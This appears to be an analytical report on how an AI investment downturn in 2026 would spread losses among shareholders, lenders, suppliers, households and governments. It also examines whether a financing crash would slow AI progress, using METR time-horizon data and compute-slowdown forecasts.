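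| Who lost | Holders of ordinary shares | Shareholders, lenders and technology workers | Translation researchers and a few leading laboratories | Start-ups, Lisp machine makers and young researchers |
| What remained | A national network | Fibre and the ducts that hold it | A growing research community | Rule-based software, speech recognition, neural networks |
| Recovery | Dividends still below their peak in 1870 | 15 years for the Nasdaq; traffic never stopped growing | Interest never fell | About 25 years for conference attendance |

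The railway mania most closely resembles how companies are spending on AI. The largest cloud companies are building partly to stop rivals from taking customers, and people already use and pay for the service. The companies have also signed contracts that will keep construction going even if share prices fall. However, their chips will not last nearly as long as railway track.

The telecom crash most clearly illustrates the danger of relying on one growth rate. An AI company that plans for several more years of its present growth makes the same kind of bet as a carrier that expected traffic to keep doubling every 100 days. Investors today have better evidence, though, because Anthropic has to report to its shareholders on its revenue and commitments, whereas most internet carriers did not publish their traffic.

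AI in 2026 has little in common with AI in the early 1970s, when a handful of government agencies paid for the field and it had almost nothing to sell. The late 1980s are a better warning, because specialised machines lost their market within a few years of becoming fashionable and customers gave up on products that worked but cost too much to maintain. Today's AI industry is larger and its products are more capable. The best-known expert system of that era and its companion saved one company $40 million a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn more than three thousand times as much.

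The little-remembered British railway boom of the 1860s may be a better comparison for the financing of the AI boom. Companies added about as much track as in the 1840s, and in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, Odlyzko (2022) compares the way they raised the money to the financial innovations behind the crisis of 2008. Opaque accounts and looser regulation made this financing possible. Nvidia's investments in its own customers and its guarantees for them are similarly opaque, because an outsider cannot easily tell which company would have to pay if one of those customers failed.

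## Who would bear the losses

When an AI company fails, its contracts determine who loses money first. Many of those contracts are private, so outsiders can work out only part of the answer, but the general order is well known. Shareholders lose first, then junior lenders, then senior lenders. A guarantor, which has promised to pay if the borrower does not, takes on part of the lenders' loss. The public bears losses last, through taxes, electricity bills or lost jobs.

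### A failed data centre, step by step

Suppose a developer builds a data centre for $10 billion. The owners put in $2 billion of their own money as equity. Junior lenders supply $2 billion at a high interest rate, because they are repaid only after the senior lenders. Senior lenders supply the other $6 billion at a lower rate. A frontier lab rents the whole site, and its rent pays the interest.

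Then the lab stops paying, no other tenant will pay as much, and the data centre sells for $5.5 billion.

1. The senior lenders are first in line, so they take all $5.5 billion. They lose $0.5 billion.
2. Nothing is left for the junior lenders, who lose their $2 billion.
3. The owners also lose their $2 billion.

If the chip supplier had guaranteed $1.5 billion of the debt to win the order, the lenders would receive $7 billion in all. The senior lenders would get back their full $6 billion, and the junior lenders would get $1 billion, half of what they lent.

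| | Money put in | Loss without a guarantee | Loss with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Junior lenders | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Senior lenders | $6 billion | $0.5 billion | None |
| Chip supplier | None | None | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

The guarantee leaves the total loss unchanged and moves a third of it to the supplier's shareholders.

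The data centre could sell for $5.5 billion without a panic. If its cost is split between five-year chips and twenty-year buildings as in the earlier break-even example, then after three years the chips would be worth $2.4 billion and the buildings $3.4 billion, or $5.8 billion together, even if AI were thriving. The senior lenders lost money because the borrower repaid none of the loan as the chips aged.

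A long lease also protects lenders less than it seems to. If the tenant goes bankrupt, US law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to three years' worth at most, and the landlord shares whatever is left with the tenant's other creditors. Lenders financing a building whose only tenant is an unprofitable lab therefore have good reason to ask for a guarantee from a richer company.

### Circular financing

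The richer company is often one of the tenant's suppliers. In circular financing, a supplier funds or guarantees its own customer. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments, or about $1.47 for each dollar of funding.

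Hyperscalers provided much of the equity, which went to financially weaker companies. Those companies owe about $320 billion of the debt, according to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. A handful of them have received most of the financing and made most of the commitments, so losses could start with very few bankruptcies.

The IMF calls the danger "wrong-way risk" because an investor's stake loses value just when the sales it was meant to secure disappear. Suppose the chip supplier in the example also put in half of the owners' equity, and the data centre spent $6 billion on its chips. When the tenant defaults, the supplier suffers what Jason Wu of the IMF called a "triple whammy": it loses its $1 billion stake, pays $1.5 billion on the guarantee and gets no order for the next set of chips.

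A supplier as profitable as Nvidia could afford this. In November, it reported net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that margin, it would have earned about $3.4 billion on the chips and still be $0.9 billion ahead after paying for the failure. The larger loss would come from a fall in its share price, which depends on orders it has not yet received.

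Nvidia has agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and to put another $105 billion towards an OpenAI data centre, according to Landymore (2026), in *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, describes the second sum as a guarantee of up to $105 billion in lease payments on a campus in Ohio. If so, Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI defaulted. At its latest rate of profit, Nvidia would earn $105 billion in about five months, but OpenAI is most likely to default when Nvidia's own sales are falling.

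Circular deals are not necessarily deceptive, since a chip maker that understands AI demand better than a bank does may be right to back a customer that the bank would refuse. But the deals make demand harder to measure, and they tie together companies whose shares investors may have bought to spread their risks.

### Hyperscaler shareholders, lab investors and staff

Shareholders in the hyperscalers would probably lose the most money, though few would be ruined. If Amazon or Microsoft built a data centre that nobody wanted, its profit and share price would fall, but it could still repay its lenders with income from its other businesses. Moody's chief credit officer, Atsi Sheth, said in October that the large hyperscalers entered this cycle with plenty of cash, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

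Investors in the frontier labs have no such cushion, and their losses would depend on when they bought. SoftBank bought OpenAI shares in April 2025 at a valuation less than a quarter of the $1.25 trillion that OpenAI sought in autumn 2026. If OpenAI's value fell to $500 billion, investors who had paid the later price would lose 60% of their money, while SoftBank's April 2025 shares would still be worth about two-thirds more than they cost, ignoring new share issues. But SoftBank would have to report a large write-down, a loss that a company records when something it owns becomes less valuable. A write-down takes no cash out of the company, but lenders who accepted the shares as collateral could ask for more collateral.

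Early investors in Anthropic, which is now a public company, are also better placed than late ones. Someone who bought at the opening price on 19 November was down about 27% by the close on the 24th.

Lab employees could lose their savings and their jobs at once in a crash. They usually hold ordinary shares, while investors in private start-ups usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back first. Suppose investors have put $50 billion into a lab on these terms and another company buys it for $40 billion. The investors would take all $40 billion, and an engineer whose shares were worth millions at the last valuation would get nothing. Some AI employees planned to give much of this wealth to AI safety groups, which would lose those donations.

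### CoreWeave and other neoclouds

The neoclouds, which rent out AI chips and often borrow heavily to buy them, are the most likely to default. In October the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16%, and Minevich cites a Reuters report that put the chance of a default within five years at nearly 63%.

The yield is the return a buyer would earn at the current price if CoreWeave paid everything it owes. When investors get nervous, the price falls and the yield rises. At a 16% yield, a bond that pays 9% a year and has five years left sells for about 77 cents on the dollar, so someone who bought it at full price has lost 23 cents per dollar without any default.

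The default estimate probably restates market prices. A 63% chance over five years is about 18% a year. If lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar from a bankrupt borrower, a standard assumption, they need about 12 percentage points of extra interest a year to cover their expected losses. Adding the roughly 5% that the US government pays to borrow gives 17%, close to the yield on the bonds. Part of that yield compensates investors for taking risk, so the true chance of default is probably below 63%, though still very high for a company that AI labs rely on.

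Expensive borrowing makes failure more likely. Under the earlier assumptions, a $10 billion data centre needs revenue of $4.4 billion a year if its funders require an 8% return, and $6 billion if they require 16%. A neocloud that has to pay the higher rate on new data centres would need 36% more revenue than a hyperscaler that pays the lower rate and rents out the same chips, and customers have no reason to pay the difference.

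Nvidia's agreement to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity runs through 2032, past the date when CoreWeave's bonds fall due. Bond buyers still wanted a 16% return, which suggests they think the agreement covers too little of the business to protect them. In the same period, two Australian data-centre companies suspended plans to sell shares to the public, citing unstable markets. Such companies usually repay old loans with new ones, so they are in danger when they can't raise money.

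Oracle is in a stronger position than the neoclouds but a weaker one than the largest hyperscalers. In December 2025 the Bank of England included the price of insurance against an Oracle default among its warning signs, according to The Edge Singapore. Oracle kept a smaller share of its revenue as spare cash than some larger rivals. But its older software and database services would keep earning money in an AI crash, so its shareholders could lose a great deal before its lenders lost anything.

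### The Bank of England's findings of November 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, is one of the most detailed official accounts of how AI companies borrow. It concludes that their financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to another.

The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider fairly safe borrowers. Together with chip makers and data-centre operators, the hyperscalers are borrowing more than the British government. The IMF puts their share at 10%, up from less than 1% two years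 earlier. Both percentages are shares of newly issued bonds, so a pension fund that owns a broad mix of old and new bonds will have a smaller share of its money in AI.

The Bank also estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. The total includes debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup lending facilities (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). It covers Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026).

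This $4 trillion is not an estimate of losses, because a company that has promised $50 billion in rent over twenty years gets the use of a building in return, and could use it for something else or rent it out. The total also overlaps with the $3 trillion of future spending that Bloomberg counted, so adding the two would count many contracts twice. The Bank worries that nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much they would have to pay in a bad year. A hyperscaler often sets up a separate company to borrow the money and build the data centre, then supports that company with a lease or a guarantee. In the worked example, the supplier's $1.5 billion guarantee would probably have appeared only in the notes to its accounts until the tenant defaulted.

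The Bank found that the autumn sell-off had so far had limited effects on other markets and that the UK financial system was resilient, although some hedge funds made the fall in share prices worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. Nasdaq companies had lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week, so the finding is evidence that the financial system can survive a large fall in AI shares. It is weaker evidence about defaults, because no large AI borrower had failed. The Bank warns that in a more severe shock, funds with losses on shares might also have to sell government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs for people with no connection to AI.

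The Bank thinks AI companies' demand for funding may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, so other borrowers, including governments and people with mortgages, may already be paying a little more. If so, a downturn in AI financing would bring them some relief.

### Private lenders, insurers, pension funds and banks

Private credit funds lend money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy people. Their loans are rarely traded, so a fund can keep reporting a loan at full value for some time after the borrower gets into trouble. Pension savers might therefore not learn of a loss until a year or more after the crash.

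Vamvakidis and Wu describe how a problem in these funds could spread. Some of the funds have promised companies loans on demand. In a crisis many companies would ask for the money at once, and the funds would run short and stop lending to others. Insurers and pension funds also rely more than they used to on the same few asset managers, who might all sell at the same time. A profitable manufacturer could then lose its credit because an unrelated data centre had failed.

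Banks lend to many of these funds. In the IMF's latest stress test of a severe global downturn, banks holding 22% of the world's bank assets ended with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. Bank capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. The test covers far more than AI, and the IMF judges that banks as a whole would remain resilient.

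AI companies other than the hyperscalers have borrowed fairly little by the standards of a banking crisis. Minevich cites a Morgan Stanley projection of nearly $570 billion in AI-related debt issued worldwide in 2026. Subtracting the Bank of England's figure for the hyperscalers leaves about $265 billion. If all those borrowers defaulted and lenders recovered 40%, the lenders would lose about $160 billion. This estimate leaves out loans from earlier years and mixes two institutions' definitions, but it is far less than the roughly $4 trillion that the IMF, in April 2009, expected financial institutions to lose in the crisis of that time. Defaults on AI debt would have to cause much larger losses outside AI to do comparable harm.

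### Asian suppliers, electricity customers and local governments

American companies buy most of their AI hardware from Asia, so a cut in construction would quickly hurt Asian exporters. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year before, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to 凤凰网. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in an interview that Asian hardware makers have gained the most from AI spending (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). These exports have concealed weak consumer spending at home. If American companies cancelled their orders, South Korean workers who own no AI shares could lose their jobs.

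Imports also limit how far US output would fall. If a company spends $100 on servers and $80 goes to foreign manufacturers, only $20 counts towards US output, so US output falls by about $20 when the company stops buying. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) finds that imports offset much of the AI investment in the US growth figures. Construction workers and electricians are still at risk, because buildings have to be built on site.

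Electricity customers can lose money when a power company builds for a data centre that closes. Suppose the company spends $1 billion on lines and power stations and plans to recover the cost evenly over 30 years. If the data centre closes after five years, about $833 million remains to be recovered. If a million households covered all of it over the remaining 25 years, each would pay about $33 a year, before interest. Regulators decide how to split the remaining cost between customers and the company's shareholders.

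Some regulators have tried to prevent this. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered the utility AEP Ohio to charge new data centres for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Such a rule works well when a hyperscaler changes its plans, but it protects against a developer's bankruptcy only to the extent that the utility collected money or guarantees beforehand.

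Local governments would lose the tax they expected on buildings and equipment. Those that granted tax breaks or paid for roads to attract a data centre might not get the money back. These losses would be small compared with those on Wall Street, but a small county with one very large taxpayer cannot spread its risk.

### How much households could lose

A downturn would affect far more people through their savings. Shares make up 21% of US household wealth, about a quarter more than at the height of the dot-com boom, according to The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*. AI-related assets accounted for nearly half the increase in Americans' wealth over the preceding year.

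Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist who was formerly the IMF's second-in-command, made the best-known estimate of what these households could lose. In an essay for The Economist that Ara (2025) reprinted, she calculated that a crash of the same size as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion, equal to about 70% of a year's US output. Foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion. Her method has three steps:

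1. Apply the percentage fall of the dot-com crash to the shares that people own now.
2. Estimate how much less people spend for each dollar of wealth they lose.
3. Work out what this cut in spending does to the economy as a whole.

Gopinath found that growth in consumer spending would fall by 3.5 percentage points and overall US growth by 2 points, before counting any cut in investment. In May 2026 she raised the estimated fall in overall growth to 2.5 points and described the result as a recession (Gopinath (2026), in *The Third Wave*). The IMF expects the US economy to grow 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so a 2.5-point fall would mean output shrinking by about 0.2%.

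Estimates of household losses depend most on how far share prices are assumed to fall. Econbrowser's *What If?*, a response to Gopinath's essay, puts US households' holdings of shares and mutual funds at about $51 trillion in mid-2025. It considers a 26% fall, based on the dot-com period, which would cost households about $13 trillion. A $20 trillion loss would require a fall of about 39%. Economists could describe either fall as a repeat of the dot-com crash, depending on which shares and dates they choose.

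The second step, from lost wealth to lower spending, is also uncertain. Gopinath's figures imply that people spend about 3.5 cents less for each dollar they lose, if the whole effect comes within a year. Econbrowser uses 2.7 cents, from a Bank of France study by Bigot and Espic. That study attributes about half of US consumption growth in 2025 to rising share prices. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper, Mitra and Rapach (2026) find that the effect has become stronger over time. For falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500, they project cuts in consumption that are large by historical standards.

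The next table is a rough calculation for falls of those sizes, not Mitra and Rapach's results. It uses the $51 trillion figure from Econbrowser and US consumer spending of about $21 trillion a year.

| Fall in share prices | Household loss | Cut in spending at 2.7 cents per dollar | Cut in spending at 3.5 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $12.8 trillion | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 35% | $17.9 trillion | 2.3% | 3.0% |
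| 50% | $25.5 trillion | 3.3% | 4.3% |

This kind of average doesn't show who spends less. Rich households own most shares and can lose a good deal without changing how they live. A couple about to retire may cut back sharply after a smaller loss. The people who lose work as a result, such as restaurant staff and builders, may own no shares.

The autumn 2026 sell-off was much milder than any case in the table. In Econbrowser's scenario, share prices do not recover by the end of the year, leaving households about $3 trillion poorer. If they cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, they would spend about $81 billion less, or 0.4%. Consumption had grown 2.5% over the previous year, so growth would slow but remain positive. Econbrowser adds that a disorderly fall could frighten people into cutting spending by more than their losses justify.

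Gopinath and Econbrowser disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Gopinath considers a loss roughly seven times as large as the one Econbrowser considered in November 2026. Which conclusion applies depends on how far prices fall, and neither method can help estimate that.

Other countries are also more exposed than they were in 2000. Gopinath puts foreign holdings of US shares at $41 trillion, equal to 44% of the rest of the world's output, compared with about 20% before the 2008 crisis. In past crises the dollar usually rose, which reduced foreign investors' losses in their own currencies. She doubts it would rise again, and the IMF's worst scenario also includes a weaker dollar.

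### Official scenarios for growth and jobs

The IMF published three scenarios in October 2026. In the first, AI spreads widely and raises productivity, so economies grow quickly with little inflation. In the second, AI works but chip makers cannot keep up with demand, which raises prices and interest rates for a while. In the third, AI disappoints, or AI companies earn much less than investors expected. US investment and Asian exports then fall, and share prices crash.

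The third scenario lowers world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. The IMF expects growth of 3.4% in 2027, so if 2028 were otherwise similar, a crash could reduce growth to about 2.1%. That would be a very poor year, though far better than 2009, when the world economy shrank. The IMF stresses that the scenario is not a forecast, and it does not say which of the three is most likely. The IMF's head adds in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) that a serious incident involving a frontier model or a cyberattack could also shake investors' confidence. AI companies could therefore lose their funding because their technology was too capable to control.

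These scenarios cover growth in more detail than jobs. Under Okun's law, a common rule of thumb, US unemployment rises by about one percentage point for every two points of lost growth. Gopinath's 2.5 points would then raise it by about 1.25 points, putting roughly two million Americans out of work. The rule is approximate, and it may become less reliable if companies that need to save money replace staff with AI software they already have. The IMF's estimate that about 40% of the world's jobs are exposed to AI covers jobs the technology may change, not jobs at risk in a crash.

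### Whether governments would rescue the industry

Akhil Bhardwaj, who teaches strategy at the University of Bath, thinks taxpayers could end up paying. In *If the AI bubble does burst*, he draws a comparison with the banking crisis of 2008, when Britain spent £23 billion on rescues and the United States an estimated $498 billion. Governments saved the banks because the economy could not work without them. Hospitals, schools, courts and passport offices are starting to depend on AI in a similar way, and AI companies are tied to one another by investments and contracts. A government might therefore decide it couldn't let a large AI company fail.

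A government may have reason to keep an AI service running, but it can do so without rescuing the company's owners. If a lab went bankrupt, a court could let it keep operating while it looked for a buyer, and the data centres would still be there. Customers could also move to another lab's model, with some trouble and expense. A bank failure is harder to handle this way because depositors can all demand their money within hours, and the failure can freeze payments between companies that have never dealt with the bank.

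The case against a government rescue rests on who would bear the losses. US household debt is 67% of output, down from 97% in 2007, and Gopinath thinks banks are in much better shape than they were then. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have large profits from other businesses, so they could absorb their own failed investments and buy bankrupt competitors' data centres cheaply, as survivors of the dot-com crash did with fibre-optic networks. Most of the money at risk is in shares, and governments rarely compensate shareholders for their losses, though they have often protected depositors and sometimes bondholders.

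This argument is stronger if a crash hits only the weaker companies. The hyperscalers now borrow because their spare cash is shrinking as they build, and they have promised to support many of the companies that might fail. If customers lost interest in AI altogether, Microsoft would not want a bankrupt neocloud's chips at any price and might be trying to get out of its own leases.

A government could also support the industry without calling it a rescue. It could guarantee new loans, sign large contracts for computing power or buy shares in a chip maker, and justify all of it on national security grounds. The Trump administration's statements in November 2025 were ambiguous. David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI, but less than three weeks later he warned that the country could not afford to let AI investment go into reverse.

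Governments have less money for a rescue than they had in 2008. By Gopinath's figures, US federal debt was about 40% of output before that crisis and is now 108%. A government that borrowed heavily to save AI companies might have to pay higher interest on all its debt, and voters who already resent the companies would object. But a government short of money may find a guarantee especially tempting, because it requires no spending up front.

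Shareholders would therefore probably bear most of the direct losses, and the public would be hurt mainly by a weaker economy. A broad bailout becomes plausible if AI losses stop banks or credit markets from working, because then the government would be protecting borrowers who have nothing to do with AI. Vamvakidis and Wu want regulators to make that less likely by limiting how much banks can lend to AI companies and private credit funds, and requiring them to hold more capital against those loans. Such rules would have to be in force before the crash, when the loans still look profitable and the companies can still argue that the rules are unnecessary.

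## Whether AI progress would slow

A financing downturn slows AI research only when labs buy less computing power, run fewer experiments or lose staff. Investors can lose trillions of dollars without any AI model getting worse. Labs could cut experiments within weeks, but the supply of new chips might take years to adjust, so the length of a downturn matters as much as its depth.

### When a downturn would reach each input

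*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the computing power behind AI progress into training new models, running experiments, and running AI systems that help with research. The other inputs are data, researchers and algorithms (the methods that determine how capable a model a lab gets from a given amount of computing power). The timings below are rough estimates based on how labs pay for each input.

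| Input | How a lab pays for it | When a downturn would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Data-centre contracts signed years ahead | After one to three years, or at once if the lab cannot pay its present bills |
| Computing power for experiments | A share of the chips it already uses | Within weeks, if paying customers need the chips |
| Researchers | Salaries and company shares | Hiring slows within months, and some people leave when their shares lose value |
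| Data | Mostly collected already, some bought from specialists | New purchases fall within months |
| Better algorithms | Researchers find them by experiment | Some months after the experiments shrink |
| AI that does research | The same chips that serve customers | Within weeks |

Experiments are the most exposed to cuts because they earn nothing yet and a lab can stop them without breaking a contract. They also use most of the research computing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of it. But cutting research chips may slow research less than proportionally. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling research computing doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, a lab that moved half its research chips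 to serving paying customers would keep about 71% of its research speed.

The two leading labs could operate without new investment for different lengths of time. OpenAI's cash would last about three years at its third-quarter rate of loss, but only if the company stopped expanding, which its commitments make difficult. Anthropic was making an adjusted operating profit, so it could keep paying its researchers as long as its customers stayed. It will also keep receiving chips, because it cannot cancel most of its supply contracts.

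### How fast AI is improving now

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of completing a task from the time the task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A 27-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the AI can work alone.

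*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

AI is further behind on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the usual charts greatly overstate what AI can do in a real job. He compares a projected horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability with usage data from inside OpenAI and Google, and his ratios imply real figures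 of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The gap is too large to ignore, although, as Naam discusses, some of the jobs that employees give to AI may be impossible for anyone.

For judging a slowdown, the growth rate of AI time horizons matters more than their level and is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so models passed through that range easily. That ease cannot explain the growth since March 2025, when horizons were already about an hour.

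A second measure, pretraining loss, also improved faster in 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

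The jump in OpenAI's perplexity results may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, which fits gw's account. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement error. Broader indices of capability show no matching jump. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If gw is right, OpenAI caught up using chips it already had, and would need many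 more to make another such jump.

Models improved greatly during the years when the loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of their prediction error, was nearly flat. Labs were getting better at reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. One source of progress can therefore stall for years while another makes up for it.

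### Forecasts with slower growth in computing

Whitfill and colleagues made the most direct forecast of what happens if computing power grows more slowly. Their argument has three steps:

1. The tasks a model can do depend on its effective computing, which is training computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments. Ideas get harder to find, so steady improvement requires ever more computing for experiments.
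3. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and computing power both grew at steady exponential rates. The first two steps then imply that the growth rates are proportional.

If the growth rate of computing halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete at a given reliability. Whitfill and colleagues applied this relationship to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. They calculated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed comes after computing growth has slowed.

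The paper tests the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share a training method but differ in how much computing was used. Time horizons rose with computing at a similar rate in both families, but levelled off slightly for the largest models. If that levelling is real, the delays get longer, with the delay for week-long tasks rising from two years to seven. However, two families are not much evidence. Including human researchers changes the results less. If staff numbers keep growing, halving computing growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

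Experiments at MIT support the second step. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that many famous improvements to algorithms save little computing in small models. Most of the gains they could reconstruct came from two changes that help more as models grow. The larger was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at reaching an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. Some of the apparent progress in software therefore comes from bigger computers, and would stop if computing stopped growing. The researchers trained only tiny models, so the figures for large ones are extrapolations.

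The forecast's dates are already outdated, because time horizons used to double every seven months and now double about twice as fast. At the present rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in under ten months. A downturn that began today would probably come too late to prevent that.

### How long a milestone would be delayed

Suppose a milestone is three years away at current rates of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year.

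1. Effective computing grows 5 × 3.5 = 17.5-fold a year.
2. The milestone therefore requires 17.5 × 17.5 × 17.5, or about 5,400 times today's effective computing.
3. If computing growth falls to 1.5-fold, effective computing grows 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25-fold a year.
4. The time needed is log(5,400) ÷ log(5.25), or about 5.2 years.

| After the downturn | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3.0 |
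| Computing grows 1.5-fold, algorithms still 3.5-fold | 5.2 |
| Computing grows 1.5-fold, algorithms only twofold for want of experiments | 7.8 |
| Computing grows 1.5-fold, and algorithms slow in proportion, to about 1.4-fold | 11.9 |

The last row follows the theory of Whitfill and colleagues. With starting rates of fourfold for computing and threefold for algorithms, the three delayed answers become 5.0, 6.8 and 10.3 years. The rate for algorithms is the least certain figure. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates of four- to fivefold for model capabilities, with ranges from no improvement to tenfold.

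Growth in installed computing power could slow to 1.5-fold a year without any fall in purchases. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that installed computing power quadruples each year. At that rate, an industry with 100 units would buy 300 more in a year and have 400. If it kept buying 300 a year, it would have 1,300 after three more years, which is growth of about 1.5-fold a year. Better chips would raise that figure somewhat, and worn-out chips would lower it. A crash that cut purchases in half would slow growth more than any case in the table.

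The table also assumes that the slowdown is permanent. If it lasts two years and the old rates then return, the three scenarios would delay the milestone by only about 10, 15 and 18 months. Contracts already signed would further delay the start of the slowdown. By this arithmetic, a short crash would delay AI progress by roughly a year, and only a long one could move a forecast of AGI from this decade to the next.

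### Whether AI could do the missing research

All of these delay estimates assume that AI does little to speed up the discovery of better algorithms. If AI doubled the pace, so that algorithms improved 3.5-fold every six months, the milestone would arrive in just under three years even with computing growth of 1.5-fold. The disagreement over whether a crash would slow AI is therefore largely about how much research AI can do without more chips.

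The best evidence on whether progress would slow is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment.

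In a recent comment in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist offers another explanation, pointing out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that doubling. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 looks much the same, so it may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. In that case, the acceleration is little evidence of what AI researchers could do in a downturn, and the long delays in the table still apply.

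Even if METR is right, AI's help with research may not be enough to offset a shortage of computing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate by itself, without more chips or people, only if each one-point rise in a capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9%, though that figure has been rising. Below the 15% threshold, AI assistance eases a shortage of computing but cannot fully make up for it.

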